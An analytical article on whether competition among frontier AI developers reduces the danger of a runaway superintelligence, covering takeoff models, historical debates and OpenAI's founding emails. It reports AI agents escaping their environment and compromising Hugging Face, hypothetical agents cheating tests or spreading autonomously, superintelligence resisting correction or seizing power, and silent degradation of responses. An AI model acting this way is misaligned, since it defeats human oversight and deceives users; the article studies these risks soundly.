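# Has competition between frontier AI models removed the danger of a runaway system?

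## The claim and what it asserts

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that AI pessimists had wrongly predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave every other model behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, several companies had models of about the same strength. His widely discussed post is one version of a broader claim that the main danger from AI was a single system that would pull far ahead of all its rivals, and that close competition between developers has removed or at least reduced that danger.

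Two days earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-5, which much of the press and many officials in Washington found underwhelming. Sacks based his argument on three observations about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading models scored similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. Companies overtook one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible once one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also specialising in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas pessimists had expected one model to become all-knowing.

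Sacks quoted Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and writer, on what should follow from this. In his essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" and no single dominant AI. The essay predates GPT-5, since Healthcare Economist's *AI Quotation* (2025) quoted it on 4 August. Srinivasan holds that current AI amplifies the person who uses it, because somebody has to write the prompts and check the output. On the podcast episode *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, from The Cognitive Revolution, he also argued that AI must stay at least symbiotic with people, since computers cannot replicate themselves without human support. The "fusions" are therefore people equipped with AIs. He allows that these limits may fall one day, and the podcast's host said their most consequential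 disagreement was over how independent AI is likely to become in the next five to ten years.

Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks". He said five major American companies were competing at the frontier but did not name them; Nick Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, listed eight candidates. Sacks estimated that freely available models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He added that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. This last reason for calm does not depend on competition. It would hold even if only one company built AI, and it would fail for every company at once if models began to form their own aims.

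Sacks claimed less than some readers thought. He wrote that the race was highly dynamic, that the situation "could change", and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. Thirteen months later he was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as a "duopoly", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced. He also thought AI could do harm. He considered the likeliest dystopia to be "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which governments use the companies' content-safety departments to censor, and he valued having several strong companies because they make such a union harder. According to a sympathetic article, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he had called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry in May 2025, while insisting that the alarm far exceeded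 the evidence.

Later accounts quickly dropped the qualifications. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* said the big takeaway was that the fear of one dominant model "now looks far-fetched". The Financial Times went further the same month, reporting analysts' view that Washington had turned to promoting American chips and models, "with AGI no longer considered a risk". That line, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in dismay in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, is a much flatter statement than anything in Sacks's post.

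The economist Tyler Cowen supported the post and reprinted it in full on the blog Marginal Revolution under the heading *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen liked GPT-5 but thought it counted against the extreme scenarios for AI, both utopian and destructive. Mowshowitz replied to this general line of thought that a botched launch and an inflated name had made a respectable refinement look like a failure. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, expressed concern that people like Sacks would gain a false sense of security. It noted that GPT-5 was exactly on the exponential trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

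That is a good answer to anyone who thought progress had stalled, but a weaker one to Sacks, who praised the progress and denied only that one model was pulling away from the rest. A steady trend that several companies share is consistent with his claim.

### The vocabulary

In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, complains that people talk past each other with abstractions such as "multipolar versus unipolar" or "fast versus slow takeoff". He recommends telling the story instead. Most of the terms in this debate belong to a single story.

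In the runaway scenario, a developer builds artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Srinivasan uses the term more loosely when he writes that there are already "many AGIs", because the 2025 models he is describing fell short of this definition. The developer then sets its AGI to work on AI research. If the AI produces a better AI, which then does that research better, and so on, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Partial automation may already be speeding up research. METR concluded in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI models, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

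Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the world had already entered the age of superintelligence. He was judging AI task by task, with driving and protein analysis among his examples, as Kiến Thức explained in *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*. A program that analyses proteins better than every biologist but can do nothing else is superhuman in Huang's sense, but it is not the kind of superintelligence people have feared.

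A developer's lead is the time its closest rival needs to reach its present level. If the second company matches in May what the first could do in January, the lead is four months. A runaway model is a single system that improves itself so fast that no rival can catch up. A large enough lead would give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one that allows complete world domination. An example would be the ability to disable every other country's weapons before anyone could respond. The holder could then establish a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI or a world government with the power to enforce its decisions.

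An outcome is unipolar if one AI, or one actor using AI, holds most of the power, and multipolar if several do. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses the same religious labels as Srinivasan for this contrast and thinks the multipolar outcome is more likely. In his account, the unipolar outcome comes from rapid recursive self-improvement. A unipolar outcome is usually paired with a fast takeoff in this way, but either can happen without the other. A state could gather all the power during a slow takeoff by taking over the data centres on its territory and buying or blockading the rest, and several developers could in principle go through a fast takeoff at the same time.

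The number of actors also depends on open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download and run. Sacks calls these models open source, and he welcomed OpenAI's release of one just before he wrote. Once a developer has released such a model, it cannot recall the copies.

### Four steps from competition to safety

Spelled out in full, the claim is a chain:

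1. The leading models are close to one another in ability.
2. This closeness shows that no runaway takeoff is under way or coming.
3. A single runaway model was the main danger.
4. So the danger has gone, or at least shrunk.

Sacks says outright that the models are close to each other. He nearly asserts the second step too, but his "could change" allows for a possibility that the words "or coming" would rule out. He attributes the idea that a runaway model was the main danger to his opponents, whose whole narrative, he says, rested on rapid takeoff. The conclusion is more his readers' than his own. His verdict was "good news", and the headline above it, about a best-case scenario, ended in a question mark.

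Each of these statements can be true while the next is false. For example, today's models may be close in capability because no company's AI can yet do most of the work of AI research. If so, the race has not reached the stage at which the pessimists expected one company to pull away. Leapfrogging is decent evidence that a takeoff did not begin a year ago, but much weaker evidence about whether one will begin later.

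Even if no model ever runs away, the main danger may have been something else all along. The dystopia that most worries Sacks himself, a union of companies and the state, needs no takeoff. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title mocks the habit of putting a probability on catastrophe, gives little credence to the idea that AI will act on its own motivations. Its two writers, long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, nonetheless accept that governments, non-state actors and criminals can use AI to do harm, and that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. For people who hold this view, ruling out a runaway model leaves in place the dangers they took seriously.

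Removing the main danger does not necessarily reduce the total danger, so the last step can fail even though it looks the safest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, of which 6 points come from a runaway model and 4 from everything else. If competition rules out the runaway model and changes nothing else, the chance falls to 4 percent. But if competition also makes every developer hastier and so raises the other risks from 4 percent to 12, the total is higher than at the start, even though the models are close, no takeoff is coming, and the runaway model was the main danger.

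The two versions of the conclusion need different support. The claim that the danger is "gone" requires that nothing other than a runaway model was dangerous. Sacks doesn't believe that, and hardly anyone else in the debate does. The claim that it has "shrunk" is far more defensible, because it requires only that competition removes more risk than it adds. Whether it does depends on how companies behave under pressure, which benchmark tables don't show. If the argument from competition failed, that wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. Even if one company pulled far ahead tomorrow, someone could still think the risk small for a separate reason, that models have no objectives of their own.

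### Two fears inside the word "runaway"

People who worry about a runaway system may fear either of two things. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that matter. The usually suspected cause is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, an agent told to pass a test might break into the computer that holds the answers. The other fear is domination by an owner, in which a company or state keeps firm control of its AI and uses it to dominate everyone else.

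Whether people keep control and whether one party is far ahead are separate questions, which gives four situations.

| | One AI or owner is far ahead | Several are of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| People control their AIs | A company or state dominates the rest | Srinivasan's balance of power |
| People have lost control | A runaway superintelligence dominates | Many AIs are at large and none is on top |

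Competition, as long as it lasts, moves the world from the left-hand column to the right. The closeness of the models does not settle whether competition also moves the world from the bottom row to the top.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote an essay after OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios covered the essay in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Ball imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble autonomous corporations or even societies. He thinks a loss of control is entirely possible if nobody acts, and his scenario doesn't require one agent to outrun the others.

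Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist who argues for spreading AI widely, writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentration of power is the greatest risk, and that competition between several developers carries far less risk than a single laboratory would. When his interviewers asked what evidence would change his preference, he said he would reconsider if he really believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. The case for many AIs is therefore strongest for people who mainly fear AI's owners, and it needs further argument to persuade anyone more worried about the AI itself.

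Sacks has voiced both fears. His August 2025 post focused on the marriage of companies and the state. In a later remark, which Freedom Bunker reproduced in December 2026, he said his biggest worry was a frontier company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this a recipe for Frankenstein. A company could make that mistake just as easily if it had four equal rivals.

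## Why a single runaway system was feared

The expectation that one AI would leave all the others behind took about fifty years to develop. It began as an idea about feedback, and later writers added a race between rival projects. The feedback idea came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could begin recursive self-improvement, an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. According to Good, the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell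 us how to keep it under control".

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His famous passage about the intelligence explosion compares machines only with people, so it leaves open whether one machine would outpace the others or many would improve together. The conclusion that a single system would dominate requires further assumptions about how fast the explosion would be and how far behind the next project is.

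### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a takeoff that starts with a machine that matches an ordinary adult and ends with one far above the combined abilities of present-day humanity. How long the takeoff lasts is separate from how far off human-level AI is, so one can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that superintelligence would follow within a week.

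He writes the speed of the process as a fraction:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system further. Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative, since he has not specified how to measure any of its terms, but it shows that either more effort or less difficulty could lead to a fast takeoff. Doubling the effort or halving the difficulty doubles the rate of improvement.

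Bostrom thinks improving an AI system could become easier at around human level, even though researchers make the easy improvements first. Once the software works, its owner can buy more computers and run more copies. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. And if a single missing idea has been holding back progress, the system might jump from below human level to far above it as soon as somebody finds that idea.

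Parts of this argument have aged badly. Today's language models take in much of the internet during training, so they would not have a large store of unread text to learn from on reaching human level. They also run in very expensive data centres, and Bostrom noted that a project already using costly supercomputers could not cheaply multiply its computing power. The argument therefore depends more on the fraction's numerator, the effort put into improving the system.

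Bostrom divides the effort to improve an AI system into three parts: the work of the system itself, the work of the project's staff, and whatever the project can use from the rest of the world. At first, people do nearly all the work. At the point he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in ability also adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

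Two small models show how much this matters. Suppose first that recalcitrance stays constant and that all the effort comes from the system, so that effort equals intelligence, *I*. Then

*dI/dt = I/k*, which gives *I = Ae^(t/k)*.

This is exponential growth, with *k* a constant that sets the doubling time and *A* the starting level. In the second model, a constant outside effort *c* doubles the system's capability every 18 months before the crossover, roughly in line with past progress in computing. A constant effort can produce steady doubling only if improvement gets easier as capability grows. If recalcitrance is 1/*I*, the growth equation is *dI/dt = cI*. Once the system's own work counts as well, it becomes

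*dI/dt = (c + I)I*.

After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18 months. In the model, its capability then goes to infinity. Bostrom says physical limits would stop the growth before that, and that he intends the numbers only as an illustration.

Under the same equations, when the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 17 percent more capable than a rival following an identical path four months behind. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival has reached only about six times that level, although it is still exactly four months behind. The gap in ability widens this much because nearly all the leader's growth happens in those last four months.

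### How far behind the second project would be

The next step is to compare the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between rivals. Bostrom made very rough estimates of how long the United States or the Soviet Union took to follow the other in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | Lag |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
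| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

In many of these cases, spies and published research helped the laggard. Seeing that something can be done also encourages others to try. Bostrom accepts that globalisation and surveillance may shorten such lags, but he expects there to be a limit to how short they can get. Some projects have better staff or find better ideas by luck, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to change course even if it can watch everything the leader does.

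If the leader were four months ahead, as in the satellite race, and its AI reached human level on 1 January, a five-day takeoff would give it a superintelligence on 6 January. The rival's AI would not reach human level until 1 May. The leader would therefore have no real competitor for almost four months, and could use that time to prevent the rival's takeoff from ever starting.

If the takeoff lasts six years and the rival enters it four months after the leader, both projects are in takeoff together for five years and eight months. If progress is steady, the rival is never behind by more than one eighteenth of the total progress. During that time, governments can see what is happening, customers can switch, and the rival can copy what works.

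Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thinks two projects are highly unlikely to be close enough to go through a fast takeoff together. He thinks several projects are highly likely to go through a slow one in parallel, and that a moderate one could easily go either way. The six-year case is moderate by his definition, although most people in today's debate would call it slow.

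The assumption of steady progress matters a great deal, because a leader whose progress speeds up can pull away from its rivals. Bostrom compares the rivals to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. The gap between them widens when the leader passes the top and speeds down the far side. In his example, a takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. Both projects are in takeoff at once for half a year, but the leader finishes in month 12 and the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom believes this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and time to disable its competitors.

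This example is the book's best argument against inferring safety from close benchmark scores. A six-month gap may look harmless for the first nine months and then decide the outcome in the last three. But this depends on the shape of the growth curve, which Bostrom admitted was not well understood and which researchers have since tried to determine with growth models.

Bostrom also names forces that hold a leader back. Followers copy its ideas, and governments can tax it, break it up or take it over. But he argues that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. A project run by an AI might also keep its secrets better, since the AI's parts need have no private interests and rivals cannot poach them like unhappy employees. Bostrom expects that a government which saw a takeoff coming would probably try to nationalise the project,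 and that a powerful state might steal or destroy one abroad, so the single winner in his argument could be a state.

### Would the winner take over?

A lead is dangerous to others only if somebody uses it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, among others, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States tried a less aggressive approach, the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it, and the monopoly ended without producing a singleton, a single decision-making authority for the whole world.

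Bostrom explains why a human organisation might not try to seize power even when it could succeed. Conquest is expensive and raises moral objections. People hesitate to do something irreversible and unprecedented, and a state will not normally stake all its territory on a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five.

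He argues that a superintelligent AI might have none of these inhibitions. It could be a single agent with no factions, seek unlimited resources, and predict the results of its actions more accurately. A large enough technological lead would also reduce the harm involved, since the leader could disarm its rivals without hurting anyone.

Bostrom gives less support for this step than for the comparison of lags. The only historical case he works through ended in restraint, and he claims only that AIs need not have human inhibitions. That is enough to make a takeover a serious possibility, but we would need to know something about the particular AI's motives to say how likely it is.

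### Yudkowsky and Hanson on where the gains would go

In late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether the gains from self-improving AI would stay in one place. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned about superintelligence. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University. They debated again in person in 2011, and the institute published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

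Yudkowsky expected one local project to surge ahead. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. He took this as a sign that a modest change in a mind's design can greatly change its abilities. An AI that could rewrite its own code would make such changes on purpose and use each one to find the next. The process might take weeks, or even hours.

He also thought people would misread the approach to this point. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky says we place the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though they are close together on a wider scale of possible minds. An AI might take years to pass mice and chimpanzees while everyone called it dumb, then go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in about a month.

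Hanson expected the gains to spread through an economy of many contributors. He saw past growth mainly as the sum of many small innovations, made in different places by people who traded with and copied one another. He also thought a capable mind would need a large stock of knowledge and skills, which a few clever principles would not replace. If so, a single team could produce only a fraction of what its AI needed. It would have to buy, borrow or imitate the rest, and other teams would do the same with its discoveries.

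Hanson did not doubt that growth could become extremely fast. According to Bostrom, Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to about two weeks. Growth that fast would be an explosion by any ordinary standard, but a whole economy could take part in it. In a post on Econlib, a conditional supporter of Hanson expected any superintelligence to arrive "in a gradual and decentralized manner", with no dramatic first-mover advantage. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was mostly about whether the growth would be decentralized.

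Yudkowsky's forecast depends on most of the improvement coming from inside one project. The important insights must be few or deep enough for one team and its AI to find. The AI must be able to keep improving without waiting for outside data, chips or experiments. Rival projects must also fail to steal or rediscover the insights before the surge ends. If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, rivals have time to catch up.

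Hanson's forecast depends on improvements being numerous, useful in more than one system and hard for one owner to monopolise. It also depends on the usual commercial assumption that the owner of a better AI does best by selling its services. But a company might earn more by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build the next. The gains could then concentrate in that company even if each improvement were small.

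The industry that emerged fits neither forecast neatly. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. This makes powerful AI look nearer, but it also weakens the idea of a small team with a secret insight, because several companies with enough money could follow the same broad recipe. But those companies are few, and each trains its own general model, whereas Hanson expected an economy of many specialised contributors. The debate about AI that does most of its own research remains open, since no developer has yet run a laboratory that way.

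### Google, DeepMind and an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2015, the people who feared a single winner included some with the money to act. Court proceedings in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit between two founders of OpenAI, and two of the company's blog posts later made many of the founders' emails public. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015, when Sam Altman told Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world.

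Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, which then seemed to be ahead. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Musk was describing a competitor while urging his colleagues to pay more for talent, but the phrase does show what he feared. Two months later he said the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI's power. Altman had likewise argued that a distributed future was the safest, and supporters of competition still use this argument.

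The runaway scenario also affected what the founders planned to publish. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the archive, warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, told his colleagues that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

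In 2017 the founders began to suspect one another of the ambition they had attributed to Google. They had agreed that OpenAI needed a profit-making arm to pay for computing power, and they were negotiating over who would run it. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, says that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI published this account as a party to the lawsuit, but it includes an email in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He also outlined a board of up to sixteen people on which his influence would be 25 percent.

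Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, were not reassured, and on 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk that his structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI fitted with his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board the following February and later founded a rival, xAI.

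An organisation created to stop one company from winning thus faced the same problem among its own leaders. Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk's AI might obey him and that nobody would then be able to remove him. They never argued that it would disobey him.

### The promise to stop competing

Brockman described a different danger in January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and control, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that it should refuse to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the charter it adopted that year, OpenAI expressed a similar concern that late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical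 trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI honoured this clause, the number of competitors would fall. The same charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". The two promises are compatible if the surviving project shares its benefits widely, but having fewer competitors tends to concentrate power. OpenAI's founders wanted more than one contender because they feared a monopoly, but they were prepared to help another contender win in the final stage of development, when haste might be fatal.

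The clause also has large gaps. OpenAI would judge whether a rival is safety-conscious, and the details are left to case-by-case agreements. The wording fits a race with a clear leader. If several companies are equally close to AGI, none is clearly ahead of OpenAI, and it is unclear which one OpenAI should help. Sacks finds the closeness of the race reassuring, but it would make this safeguard harder to use.

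OpenAI's more recent statements emphasize concentrated power. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside for a rival, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. That may well be true in practice, but the clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in August. Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". The first principle in OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda is to resist AI's potential to gather power "in the hands of the few" (OpenAI, 2026).

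### Whether a single winner was itself the danger

Sacks assumes that his opponents mainly feared one model getting far ahead of the rest. That was truer of the OpenAI founders than of Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Bostrom does not treat a singleton as dangerous in itself. In his account, it can be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or even a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement. Whether it is desirable depends on its kind and on the alternatives with several powers, which he does not assume are safe. If a country used an overwhelming lead to replace arms races with a fair and representative global government, and did so peacefully for everyone's benefit, he isn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

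Bostrom attributes the harm to the winning system's goals. He writes in his preface that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, but that the problem of controlling one looks quite difficult. An unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so he expects humanity to get only one chance. A fast takeoff would also leave little time to notice a mistake, and a long lead would leave no other AI strong enough to intervene. These conditions help explain why nobody could correct the AI, but not why it would have the wrong goals in the first place.

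Yudkowsky's concern had the same structure. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a LessWrong entry that shares the book's title, list "the need for a theory of Friendliness" among its subjects, alongside the likelihood of a sudden takeoff. Friendliness was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people. He wanted researchers to work out how to build such an AI before anyone built a self-improving machine, because he expected no chance to fix mistakes afterwards. Even Good, who hoped for an intelligence explosion, had been optimistic only on the condition that the machine was docile.

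The OpenAI founders regarded control by one company or person as a harm, even if the AI did everything its owner asked. Close competition addresses this fear more directly than the other fears.

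## The case that competing models make the world safer

OpenAI's founders feared a single winner and hoped that having many AIs would be safer. When they announced the organisation in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether giving AI away would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied, in an exchange that the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted in *Should AI Be Open?*, that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went off the rails or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than few, especially if each could be an extension of some individual's will.

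Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of people would use AI to do serious harm. If there is only one powerful AI and its owner is chosen at random, there is a 1 percent risk that a malicious person holds all the power. If everyone has an equally strong AI, malicious people are certain to hold 1 percent of the power, but the people who hold the other 99 percent oppose them. Malicious people's average share is the same in both cases, but spreading AI replaces a small risk of total defeat with many small fights that the defenders should win. That is safer when the crime is fraud, but far more dangerous if 1 percent of the power is enough to start a pandemic.

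Alexander objected to a premise of the argument, because he doubted that anyone would be able to use the first superhuman intelligence at all. He wrote that Levy and the founders all talked about who would "use" one "as if it were a microwave or something". He also expected AI to pass from below human level to far above it too quickly for a balance to form. But he granted that if AI "saunters lazily" through the human range, the world would probably have many roughly equal AIs, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. Then the main worry would be who controls them, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. Altman's argument therefore depends on a fairly slow takeoff and on AIs that follow instructions.

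Altman still held a version of this view ten years later. In November 2025 he told a San Francisco audience that AI "could go really wrong" and that he hoped "there's way more good AI that can counteract the bad". According to Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025), he stopped short of endorsing stronger outside regulation.

By 2026 others were making the case more fully. Naam calls his version "plural AI". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Mark Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, describes balance of power as "the foundation of safety". In July the computer scientist and Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski published an essay titled *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The Washington State broadcaster TVW quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". All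 four reach the same conclusion, but they rely on several mechanisms, and competition between today's developers provides some of these much better than others.

### Customers who can leave

Many digital markets end up with one dominant supplier. People join a social network because their friends are on it, and they buy an operating system because their programs run on it, so leaving is hard even when the product is bad. Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, sees no such network effect in AI. A language model doesn't give someone better answers because their neighbours use it too, and a dissatisfied customer can take the same question to another company in a minute. He counted 14 changes in the benchmark lead, among four companies, in the year before he wrote.

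If customers can easily switch suppliers, one that raises its prices, spies on its users or slants its answers loses business. Naam also cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that in mid-2025 AI companies created about $14 of value for consumers for every dollar of revenue, as one would expect if no supplier had customers locked in.

The ability to leave is also the most direct answer to LeCun's fear of centralised control, which he holds because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". If one company's assistant answered nearly everybody's questions, small changes of emphasis could sway an election, and few people would have other answers to compare. With several assistants in wide use, a journalist can put the same question to all of them and publish the differences.

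However, customers cannot leave over something they haven't noticed. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, could silently degrade some responses when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Konwinski objects that the company assumed this decision was its to make. Public protest from researchers, rather than pressure from customers, led Anthropic to reverse the policy.

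Switching may also get harder. Meta wants to give everyone an agent that works around the clock and knows its owner's health, finances, relationships and goals. Such an agent would be hard to replace, much like a secretary of twenty years. Even where switching stays easy, it protects only customers, because a company that sells someone a tool for hurting strangers does not lose that buyer by doing so.

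### Equal tools for defenders

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better counsel. He applies the same reasoning to computer security. If only one person had a superhuman hacking AI, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first.

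The security case is the better of the two because it gives a reason why equal tools should favour the defender. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and has full access and permission to change it. Once the company has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the update, attackers can no longer use that flaw. The defender needs some advantage like this because there is no judge to decide between two equally good hackers, as there is between two sides in a courtroom.

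Naam thinks defence wins in software in the long run, but he expects intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adopt new tools quickly while hospitals and town councils do not. He also notes that many current attackers use closed commercial models and bypass their safeguards. Restricting open-weight models would not stop those attackers, and would take tools away from defenders. Meta adds that companies dealing with incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have relied on open models to patch their systems.

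This argument is harder to make for biology, because a software patch can reach a million computers overnight, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposes controls on the physical production of harmful materials and faster approval of medicines, and doesn't claim that giving everyone a biology AI would protect everyone. He also observes that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades but have rarely done so. His policies may be sensible, but their value doesn't depend on competition between AI companies.

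The statement also departs from equality on crime in general, saying that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they hold in check. To bring this about, Meta would give the government unfinished versions of new models, and engineers to work with them, before the public gets the models. This is an argument for keeping the police ahead, which is in tension with Zuckerberg's warnings about government tyranny. Ordinary commercial competition would not give the police that lead.

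### Different models, different flaws

All copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a prompt that makes one copy reveal secrets or wreck a database will probably work on the others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a LessWrong post linked to the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, therefore lists single points of failure among the dangers of having one AI project. A single project with all the capability would also be the obvious target for thieves and blackmailers.

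Suppose that each of four models has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a particular serious flaw. If the chances are independent, the chance that all four have it is only 1 in 160,000, although the chance that at least one has it rises to about 19 percent. Society would then have more small failures but hardly ever a general one. But developers train on much the same text, hire from one another and copy whatever works, so their models are likely to share some flaws. Four models may therefore give much less protection than they would if their flaws were independent.

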